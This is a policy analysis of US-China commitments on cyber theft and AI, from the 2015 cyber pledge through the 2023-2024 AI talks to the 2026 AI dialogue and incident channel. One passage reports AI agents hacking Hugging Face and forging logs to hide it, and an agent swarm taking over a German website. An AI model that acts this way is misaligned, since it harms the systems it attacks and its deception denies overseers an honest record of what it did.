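The most detailed public evidence came the following June, in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and 80 affected victims in 25 other countries. The number of compromises active each month began to fall in mid-2014. Reuters' *Chinese Economic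 Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the decline at 90 per cent over two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye was more cautious about the accord's effect, because the decline had begun more than a year before it. The company saw another drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. Since the accord, 13 of the groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Their targets included semiconductor manufacturers, an American aerospace company and a healthcare organization.

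Those later break-ins did not necessarily violate the pledge, which forbids theft but not entry. In the ten cases FireEye describes from late 2015 and 2016, the intruders planted tools for later access, collected passwords and, in two cases, packaged files to send out, but FireEye did not report seeing them take any business files. It may have caught some of the intrusions early. Several of the files concerned navigation or American military projects and could have been useful to an army as well as a company.

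The study has other limitations. FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and of victims that hired it to investigate, and it could detect only groups it had learned to recognize. It had "strong indications" that the 72 groups served Chinese interests, but doubted that the state directed all of them to the same degree, since some were contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals. Counting intrusions also gives a minor break-in the same weight as the loss of a company's most valuable design. Victims often take months to notice an intruder, so the figures for early 2016 may have been too low when FireEye published them.

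Even so, gaps in the data can't easily explain all of a fall this large. FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers and had little commercial reason to report that the threat had shrunk. Laura Galante, its director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that the company still saw break-ins and often could not tell who had sponsored them or why. "What we aren't seeing," she said, "is data theft at such a volume as before."

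### The accusations of 2018

In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation of Chinese trade practices under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows the president to answer unfair practices with tariffs. Cyber theft was one of its four subjects, according to Morrison's memorandum for the Senate Finance Committee, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*. The US trade representative's March 2018 report concluded that China was continuing a "policy and practice, spanning more than a decade" of hacking American firms for commercial information (quoted in Asia Times). An update in November found that attacks had increased since the spring and that China "shows no sign of ceasing" them (MeriTalk). In the same update, the trade representative complained that Chinese officials largely denied there was a problem and refused to change their policies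 (Tax Notes).

The trade representative was using the reports to build a legal case for tariffs, a purpose FireEye's study did not have. Much of their evidence came from security companies and other agencies. None of it included a count made by FireEye's method, so it cannot show whether theft had returned to its 2013 level or had only risen from its 2016 low.

That October, the Justice Department brought more specific charges, accusing Chinese intelligence officers and their agents of overseeing theft from aerospace companies, as The Standard reported in *US accuses China of unfair trade*. The hacking in that case ran from 2010 to May 2015, so it could not have broken a promise made in September 2015.

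The indictment of 20 December 2018 is better evidence of a violation. Prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group that security companies call APT10, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. The group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms. It had also stolen data from more than 45 American technology companies. The alleged conspiracy lasted from 2006 to 2018, well past the accord. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's promise, and several American allies condemned it the same day.

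China's foreign ministry again rejected the charges and accused the United States of hacking others. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. The intent to help Chinese companies would be the hardest element to prove. APT10 also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, a kind of spying the accord did not cover.

### Why the hacking fell and then increased

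The original decline began before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing much better. Many Americans dismissed the charges as a gesture because the officers would never appear in court, but FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken them far more seriously. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, though it may explain the further drop in the weeks before Xi's visit.

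Reform of the Chinese military has a similar timing problem, because Xi did not put the army's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force until 31 December 2015, a year and a half after the decline began. The reorganization could have kept the numbers low in 2016, while units moved and officers waited for new orders. It was also part of a longer effort to bring military and civilian hacking under central control, which included a new internet security group that Xi had headed since February 2014.

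The anti-corruption campaign began earlier, soon after Xi took power in late 2012, and it targeted officials who used state resources for their own ends. Army hackers who stole designs for a friendly company would have been obvious targets. An analysis in Lawfare therefore argues that the United States helped Xi more than it coerced him, because American reports and indictments exposed what his subordinates were doing. The alleged database for a steel company fits this explanation reasonably well, but the explanation is nearly impossible to check because Beijing has never admitted that its officers stole anything, let alone publicly punished them for it.

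Better concealment probably accounts for some of the decline. FireEye watched one group replace its tools after a report exposed them. But a second group kept the same tools from 2014 to 2016, and the company saw no coordinated change in methods across the groups. Concealment could explain the whole decline only if dozens of groups with different sponsors and skills had become much harder to detect at about the same time.

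American pressure and Xi's wish to control his own hackers seem the most likely main causes of the decline in hacking, and they would have reinforced each other. The accord may have helped keep hacking down afterward by giving Chinese officials an order from the top to cite, but no one can show how much there would have been without it.

The trade war cannot fully explain the later increase, although it is often blamed. The March 2018 report described continuing theft before Washington imposed any of the tariffs that followed from the investigation. Those tariffs did weaken China's reasons for restraint, since they penalized Beijing whether or not its hackers kept to the agreement. The change of president in January 2017 is also an incomplete explanation, because Trump's officials renewed the pledge that October. But the change did remove Obama, who had personally threatened the sanctions,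 and the new administration let the dialogue lapse soon after renewing the pledge.

A transfer of work from the army to the Ministry of State Security would explain more. The 2014 indictments concerned the army, and the 2018 indictments concerned the ministry. If the army units that were easier to detect had stopped while the ministry's more careful contractors carried on, investigators would have seen theft fall and then appear to revive as they learned to recognize the contractors. The December 2018 indictment supports this reading because it dates APT10's campaign against computer service companies from about 2014, before the accord. In that case, some of the theft that seemed to resume in 2018 had continued throughout.

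The 2015 pledge survived a change of president but probably not the trade war, its first serious political crisis. According to American evidence, China had stopped observing it, and the ministers were no longer meeting. China maintains that it has always kept the pledge. The pledge therefore does not count as durable in this report, though it may have affected behaviour more in its first two years than the 1998 promise on nuclear targeting did in 11.

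### How far the case resembles an AI commitment

Because cyber theft happens on the victim's computers, American companies could hire investigators to look for Chinese intruders without Beijing's permission. This let outsiders check whether China kept its promise, even though the accord provided for no inspections. A promise about how an army uses AI, or how a laboratory tests a new model, concerns activity inside the other country, where no foreign company can look. Criminal misuse of AI is closer to the cyber case, because an attack made with a model's help still leaves traces on the victim's machines. However, investigators might need records from the company that ran the model to show which one the attackers used.

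The motives behind the 2015 agreement also differ from those behind the AI agreements of autumn 2026. In 2015 Washington wanted China to stop commercial cyber theft and could threaten sanctions, while Beijing wanted a trouble-free state visit. After Xi's visit, only the threat remained. The AI agreements mainly require each side to talk and to warn, and neither government attached a known penalty to them. These duties are lighter, and both governments may continue to find them useful, but neither would face serious consequences for neglecting them.

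The closest parallel is between the old cybercrime hotline and the new AI incident channel. Each needs officials to agree in advance on what a message should contain, who may send it and how soon the other side must reply. Agreeing on these rules for the hotline took three ministerial meetings and a joint exercise, at a time when both presidents wanted quick results. The hotline also worked through police and security ministries, which can arrest hackers, whereas trade officials led the first AI dialogue.

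Officials would also have to decide whose behaviour each government is responsible for. The word "knowingly" let China promise restraint without answering for every hacker on its soil. An AI agreement would need a similar limit, because private companies in both countries build the models. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy.

Chinese state hackers would break the 2015 pledge if they copied the weights of an American company's unreleased AI model and gave them to a Chinese competitor, but not if they took the same files for the army's use. A stolen model, like the navigation software of 2016, could serve both commercial and military purposes. The US trade representative's update of November 2018 listed AI among the industries that Chinese hackers were targeting.

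## The first AI dialogue: Woodside 2023 and Geneva 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first US-China commitment on AI on 15 November 2023, at a country estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They promised only to hold talks, whereas the 2015 accord had forbidden a particular kind of theft. Their officials held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two years later, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still counted it as the only one.

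### How AI reached the summit

American officials had approached China about military AI before 2023 and felt they had "gotten burned" when the Chinese side did not seem to engage seriously, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, said in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). Experts outside government kept meeting. A former senior American official who took part in these Track 2 talks said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without them. The former official argued that the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides needed to get comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders.

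That may be right, but it comes from someone with a stake in the work. AI had also become hard for any summit to ignore by then. Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October. The South China Morning Post (2024) notes that China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain at the start of November. Biden told reporters at Woodside that every major leader wanted to talk about AI.

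The weekend before the meeting, the press expected much more than talks. Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two sources who said the presidents would renounce AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Specialists were sceptical about the pledge on drones, since both armed forces already had autonomous ones. A ban might also have covered very little. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), Beijing tends to call a weapon autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be switched off, which excludes nearly everything a military would want to build.

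The nuclear half of the forecast was more plausible but still delicate. Washington had just removed a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI, because the clause was discouraging other countries from signing. The day before the summit, Semafor correctly reported that the presidents would probably set up a channel for talks. It also quoted the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who expected Beijing to use the channel "to complain about tech controls".

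### Two readouts of one promise

The two governments each published a readout, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). Both mention talks on AI but otherwise have little in common on the subject.

| Point | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
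|---|---|---|
| What the presidents did | "Affirmed the need" to act through government talks | "Agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation", including government talks on AI |
| Subject of the talks | The risks of advanced AI systems, and AI safety | None given |
| Other mentions of AI | None | Three, all as a field for cooperation: two in Xi's remarks, one in Biden's |
| Technology restrictions | The United States will keep stopping others from using its advanced technology against its security | Export controls and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests, and Washington should lift its sanctions |
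| Date, place and lead officials | None | None |

The Chinese text commits more firmly to holding talks. The White House phrase "affirmed the need" falls a little short of a promise to meet, while Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) put an agreement to "establish" the talks in its headline. The American text is more definite about the subject of the talks, whereas the Chinese readout never connects AI with risk or safety. An American official preparing from the White House text would have listed dangers to discuss. A Chinese official preparing from the Chinese readout would have expected to discuss cooperation, and could reasonably have asked how the two countries were to cooperate on AI while the United States withheld chips.

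Other results of the summit were more specific. The presidents set up a working group on drugs and restored military meetings that were identified by name. The White House readout ends by listing ten subjects for continuing consultations between officials, from finance to disability, but the list does not include AI.

### Seven hours in Geneva

The first round took six months to arrange, and American officials played it down in advance. One told Radio Free Asia that the aim was to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems, with no "particular deliverables" (*US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, 2024). The Americans also planned to raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI. The official would not say whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

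Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the Chinese participants as the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces, so the people who would use AI in a war had no representative at the talks.

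About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Officials stressed that both sides wanted to avoid disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Neither government's published account mentions nuclear weapons.

The two governments issued no joint statement. Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not specify the misuse. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) describes worries in Washington at the time about China's use of AI in surveillance and the possibility that it would back political deepfakes. The official who briefed reporters beforehand had military AI in mind. A Chinese reader of the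 American statement could not tell which of these quite different complaints Washington wanted Beijing to address.

The Chinese account appeared on a foreign ministry department's social media page. According to the Geopolitechs translation, China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI and took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in the field. Both accounts say that the two sides recognized AI's opportunities as well as its risks and promised to keep carrying out what the presidents had agreed, but they share little else.

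Americans who attended have since described the talks more harshly. Four attendees told The Los Angeles Times that they had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). *MAD problem*, an article that relies on people familiar with the talks, reports that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all unless Washington first lifted its chip controls.

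The stronger version is hard to believe, because the meeting lasted seven hours and the Chinese account describes both sides presenting their views of AI's risks and their measures to govern it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had reason to blame Beijing for a disappointing meeting, yet he wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that, although Geneva brought no significant results, the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. The milder version, in which the Chinese dismissed one danger as academic and turned the conversation to chips, is more consistent with both governments' accounts. No Chinese participant seems to have given a comparable description of the Americans.

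Sullivan thinks the disagreement about runaway AI was genuine. In his view, Chinese officials saw loss of control over a far more capable model as an American problem because Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI in factories and other industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the officials were that uninterested in the risks or that unaware of them, and thinks China was simply behind in the race.

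### Why no second round followed

For some months the talks looked likely to continue. Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that they agreed on a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only progress and "next steps" on AI safety and risk, though Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, spoke of "work towards another round". Six weeks earlier, China had suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not extend that suspension to AI. Taiwan is therefore unlikely to be the reason no second round followed.

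Ryan Hass, a former American official who now runs the China centre at Brookings, a Washington think tank, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides came with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. The delegations were indeed poorly matched. The Americans sent technology officials, while a diplomat who handled relations with North America led China's delegation. *MAD problem* contrasts American technical experts with Chinese "political officials", which is unfair because the Chinese delegation included the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides for having generalists from their diplomatic and security staffs run the talks without the institutions that know how to test advanced models.

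All this helps explain why the first meeting went badly. It does less to explain why there was no second one, because governments can change their delegations and prepare better after a poor start. In August, both sides were still planning to continue the talks.

Chip controls bothered the Chinese far more than the seating plan did. Washington had imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, a month before Woodside. Early in 2024 Sullivan said that more would follow, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. Xi protested against the controls at Woodside but still agreed to the talks, and Wang protested in August but still agreed to a second round. China never publicly made the talks conditional on the controls, the way it had made the nuclear consultations conditional on arms sales. But the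 controls probably still hurt the talks, because Chinese officials had come to Geneva largely to complain about them and the Americans weren't going to change them, which left Beijing with little to gain from another meeting. Sullivan believes that Chinese leaders also saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

The American election is a good explanation for the lack of further AI talks in 2025, but a poor one for 2024, because nearly six months passed between Geneva and the vote. Sullivan said that Chinese officials did not bring up the election in August, although they recognized that transitions are sensitive periods. The two governments also went ahead with other business that autumn, including the first call between regional commanders, Biden and Xi's Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons, and the renewal of the science agreement. Chinese officials may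 well have preferred to know who won before committing to a new series of meetings, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The change of president in January 2025 mattered a great deal. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and recalls that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Center's State Department post also disappeared. Asia Society attributes the channel's lapse mainly to the lack of a technical institution with the authority to keep it going. Sullivan's account gives a simpler reason, which is that the new administration wanted less government involvement in AI generally. A stronger bureaucracy might have kept up some lower-level contact, but it could hardly have held a dialogue that the White House did not want.

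The Geneva talks most obviously lacked a concrete task. The cybercrime dialogue of 2015 had rules to write and a hotline to set up, and the 1998 maritime agreement requires a meeting every year. The AI officials only had to exchange views, and they had done so by the evening of 14 May. In August, Sullivan and Wang planned both a second round of AI talks and a call between two named commanders, but only the call took place. A call has set participants, and it is easy to tell whether it happened. That may have helped, but the call was also easier to arrange than the talks, so the comparison does not prove much.

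However, the two sides might not have been able to agree on a task even with better preparation, because Washington wanted to discuss dangers and Beijing wanted to discuss cooperation and chips. Most likely, the Chinese were in no hurry, had little to gain as long as the chip export controls stayed, and had no unfinished work to bring them back. Sullivan says that Xi and Wang Yi accepted the need for a dialogue but expected a long process. The US election then removed the American officials who had wanted the dialogue.

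### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American text on safe and trustworthy systems, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

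Each government gave up very little by supporting the other's resolution. The resolutions required no change to American export controls or to any Chinese weapon, and opposing a text that many developing countries favoured would have been embarrassing. They also gave both sides some shared vocabulary. In a statement after Geneva, Watson referred to systems that are "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and to benefits for developing and developed countries alike, closely following the March resolution. But no second round of talks followed the July resolution, so goodwill in the Assembly had little effect on the bilateral talks.

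China has a practical reason to prefer the United Nations, since a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, as the Associated Press noted. Beijing also favors some parts of the UN over others. In the autumn of 2023 it abstained on an Austrian resolution about autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to five with US support. Tong Zhao, another Carnegie scholar, told Breaking Defense that China prefers to deal with military AI in an expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus and so gives every country a veto. Washington has traditionally preferred that group as well.

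### What the unofficial meetings contributed

Brookings and Tsinghua University began a Track 2 series on AI and security in October 2019. By February 2024 it had held nine rounds, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Much of the work went into defining terms. The Tsinghua experts proposed 64 terms and the Brookings experts 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the series that met in Thailand, said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions on paper.

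According to CPIFA (2024), a Chinese foreign affairs institute, another group met by video in August 2024, with participants including Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Leading scientists met separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was among the Chinese scientists who signed statements with Western colleagues at these meetings on limits that AI developers should not cross.

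These people had some access to their governments. The Thailand meeting took place at about the same time as the Geneva round. Before it, the Americans met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and they planned to report back afterwards. The Tsinghua team included two retired senior colonels and some members who preferred not to be named. When Semafor asked the Chinese embassy about official AI talks in November 2023, its spokesman mentioned the discussions between think tanks.

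The experts' access does not show that they influenced the official talks. If the unofficial work had shaped the Geneva round, the officials should have arrived with a common agenda and some agreed terms, but by Hass's account they had no common agenda. Nor did Washington get the principle of human control over nuclear weapons from the Track 2 experts, since it had already made that commitment with Britain and France. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the meetings helped make AI a respectable subject for a summit. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the Brookings series, makes a similarly limited case for them and stresses that governments can disown the result.

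In one exercise in the series that met in Thailand, participants imagined that an AI weapon from one country, "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land", had killed a pilot from the other because of a fault in its algorithm. They soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the army that owned the weapon had already done a great deal to make its safety standards and testing visible. The group then drafted standards for investigating such an incident and for keeping the weapon out of service until its owners had fixed the fault. A government that reports an AI accident over a hotline will face the same disbelief, even if the other side answers quickly.

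## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

After the Geneva round of May 2024, American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI for more than two years. Trump and Xi revived the talks over three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should talk. In Washington in September, they named the dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, while Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" without defining them. The two governments have published very little about how the dialogue or the incident channel will work.

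### From Busan to Beijing

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, AI came up only in passing. In China's readout, Xi named it as one of several promising fields for cooperation, along with action against money laundering, telephone fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), is about trade and lists Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American chip companies and access to China's market.

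The first commitment came during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed in answer to a question that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo described the purpose broadly, as promoting AI development and improving its governance, and named no date or lead ministry.

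Bessent had been more specific five days earlier, when he told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Bessent*, 2026). Meeting that aim would require more of China than of the United States, because several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and nobody can keep a published model away from criminals. Most of the strongest American models run only on their owners' computers.

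Bessent was referring to Mythos, a model that its maker, the American company Anthropic, describes as highly adept at finding software vulnerabilities. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws or help attackers exploit them first. The Miami Herald reported in April that Bessent had praised Mythos as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China. By May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI.

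Bessent negotiated with China on trade and was also responsible for protecting banks from Mythos, the AI model that caused the most alarm that spring. It is therefore plausible that Mythos made AI a higher priority in the talks, though the evidence is mostly Bessent's own remarks.

Bessent also said that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. This is a weak explanation of China's willingness to talk. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva round led to no second one, and in April Bessent himself had put the American lead at only three to six months. His remark better explains why Washington was willing. Bessent expected the United States to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world". Guo, by contrast, described two leading AI powers working together, and it is hard to imagine Chinese officials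 accepting the dialogue as Bessent described it.

### What each side wanted by September

The best account of the preparations is *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 4 September that relies mainly on anonymous sources briefed on the planning. These sources said Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks and saw them as a major deliverable of Xi's visit to Washington. China's internet regulator had just warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks", a danger that Chinese officials had dismissed as academic two years earlier, according to the American attendees.

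Several things had changed in between. In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, and tried to hide it by forging logs. In the spring, another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Loss of control had now happened, and the models involved were American. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Chinese companies had also begun to announce products they compared to Mythos, so Beijing had more powerful models of its own to think about.

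Chinese experts were also arguing for talks, including Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre that runs the Track 2 series with Brookings. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue while incidents multiplied.

American officials wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They had also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. This would suit an administration that dislikes regulation, since the companies would do the work. But it would require rivals to tell each other about weaknesses while one accused the other of theft. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its K3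 model partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more advanced one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Washington planned to raise distillation in the talks too.

Distillation is mainly a commercial grievance, closer to the subject of the 2015 cyber accord than to safety. On the Chinese side, a blog affiliated with state media criticized Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier models apply equally to both countries.

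One of Chen's sources said that Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. If so, Track 2 played a more direct part in 2026 than anyone has shown it did in 2023. In late August, officials also discussed guardrails with outside experts at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing attended by Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister.

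Even so, less than three weeks before the summit the two sides had not decided who would attend. The Chinese lead might be He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's seven-man top committee who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend. A Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October".

### The exchange in New York

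Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September and discussed AI as part of the trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned the AI discussion the next day. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times, but it was the first only within the trade talks.

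In New York the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz also reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel. The channel was a smaller request than joint monitoring of attacks or self-policing by companies. Neither government would have to change what its companies build, and both could agree to the idea before working out the details. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, had told Reuters beforehand that the outcomes would probably be limited but that a channel for sharing observations would be an important start.

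### Two texts of the Washington agreement

Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. According to China's readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wanted them to exchange views on risks and benefits, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. Trump, according to the same readout, called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI.

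Trump's social media post that morning differed from the readout. He expected AI to be a big topic but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). The post and the readout do not quite contradict each other, since a president can want talks without wanting new rules. But the readout is Beijing's version of what Trump said, and the White House had not published its own by the next morning.

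Trump's claim about China's position had some basis. China had signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages governments from writing rules specifically for AI, at a G20 meeting on innovation in the United States in early September. Chen called this a rare show of alignment on technology. Xi's calls for human control and joint action against misuse suggest that China does want action on AI, though perhaps not the AI-specific rules that the principles discourage.

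The commitments appear in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued late on 25 September, and in a Chinese list of eight results that Xinhua published about ten hours later. China's cabinet, the State Council, posted the same wording as Xinhua. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both three-sentence passages on AI.

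| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
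| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Lead agencies and staff | None | None |

The passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording beforehand, as they did for the 2015 cyber pledge. The shared wording is a clear improvement on the two Woodside readouts. Each side got the half of "risks and benefits" it wanted in 2023, and a Chinese official can no longer say that safety is not on the agenda.

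The remaining differences are small but could matter to anyone checking whether the two governments kept their word. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American deadline but not the Chinese one. It's also unclear when the dialogue began. "Next exchange" makes sense only if the New York discussion was the first. Yet in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, the Xinhua writers Shi and Liu (2026) paraphrase a 10 November speech in which Bessent described the two countries as "currently establishing" the dialogue. In an American summary of the same speech, Bessent says that the dialogue had begun.

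More importantly, the September texts commit the two countries to only one more AI exchange. Unlike the maritime agreement of 1998 and the cyber accord of 2015, they set no frequency for meetings.

### "Super intelligence" as a diplomatic term

The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported. Trump had recently adopted the term because he disliked the word "artificial", and had used it at the UN General Assembly two days before meeting Xi. The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as does China's readout from Shenzhen two months later. China probably agreed only that Washington could use the term in its own texts.

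Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Under the researchers' meaning, an "SI incident" would exclude most of the events that the channel is supposed to cover, including the attack on Hugging Face, whose agents were dangerous because hundreds of them acted together, not because each was exceptionally intelligent. The Chinese text makes it fairly plain that the governments mean all AI. Still, if officials write procedures for the channel, they will have to define the term, which would be safer than relying on translators to treat the two names as equivalent.

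### What the channel might carry

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that, besides the exchanges on testing and human judgment, the two sides expected to set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

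This list does not include keeping models away from non-state actors, the aim Bessent stated in May, although "shared risks" could cover it. In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for checking the cyber abilities of frontier models before release, but by early September the government had not published the criteria. For the testing exchange, American officials would have to decide whether to share these unpublished criteria with their Chinese counterparts.

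The phrase "involving its models" could refer to the models of the country that sends the alert or of the country that receives it. Under the first reading, the United States would have warned China about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and China would warn the United States if a Chinese company lost control of a model. Under the second, American officials would call Beijing when hackers used a Chinese model against an American hospital. Governments complain about each other far more readily than they admit their own failures, so a channel that allows both kinds of alert will probably carry mostly complaints unless the rules require each side to report its own accidents. Washington could also complain about distillation if it decided that copying an American model was a serious incident.

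The threshold is just as unsettled. The American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security, whereas Bessent's speech referred only to "serious" ones. Some past events would meet one test but not the other.

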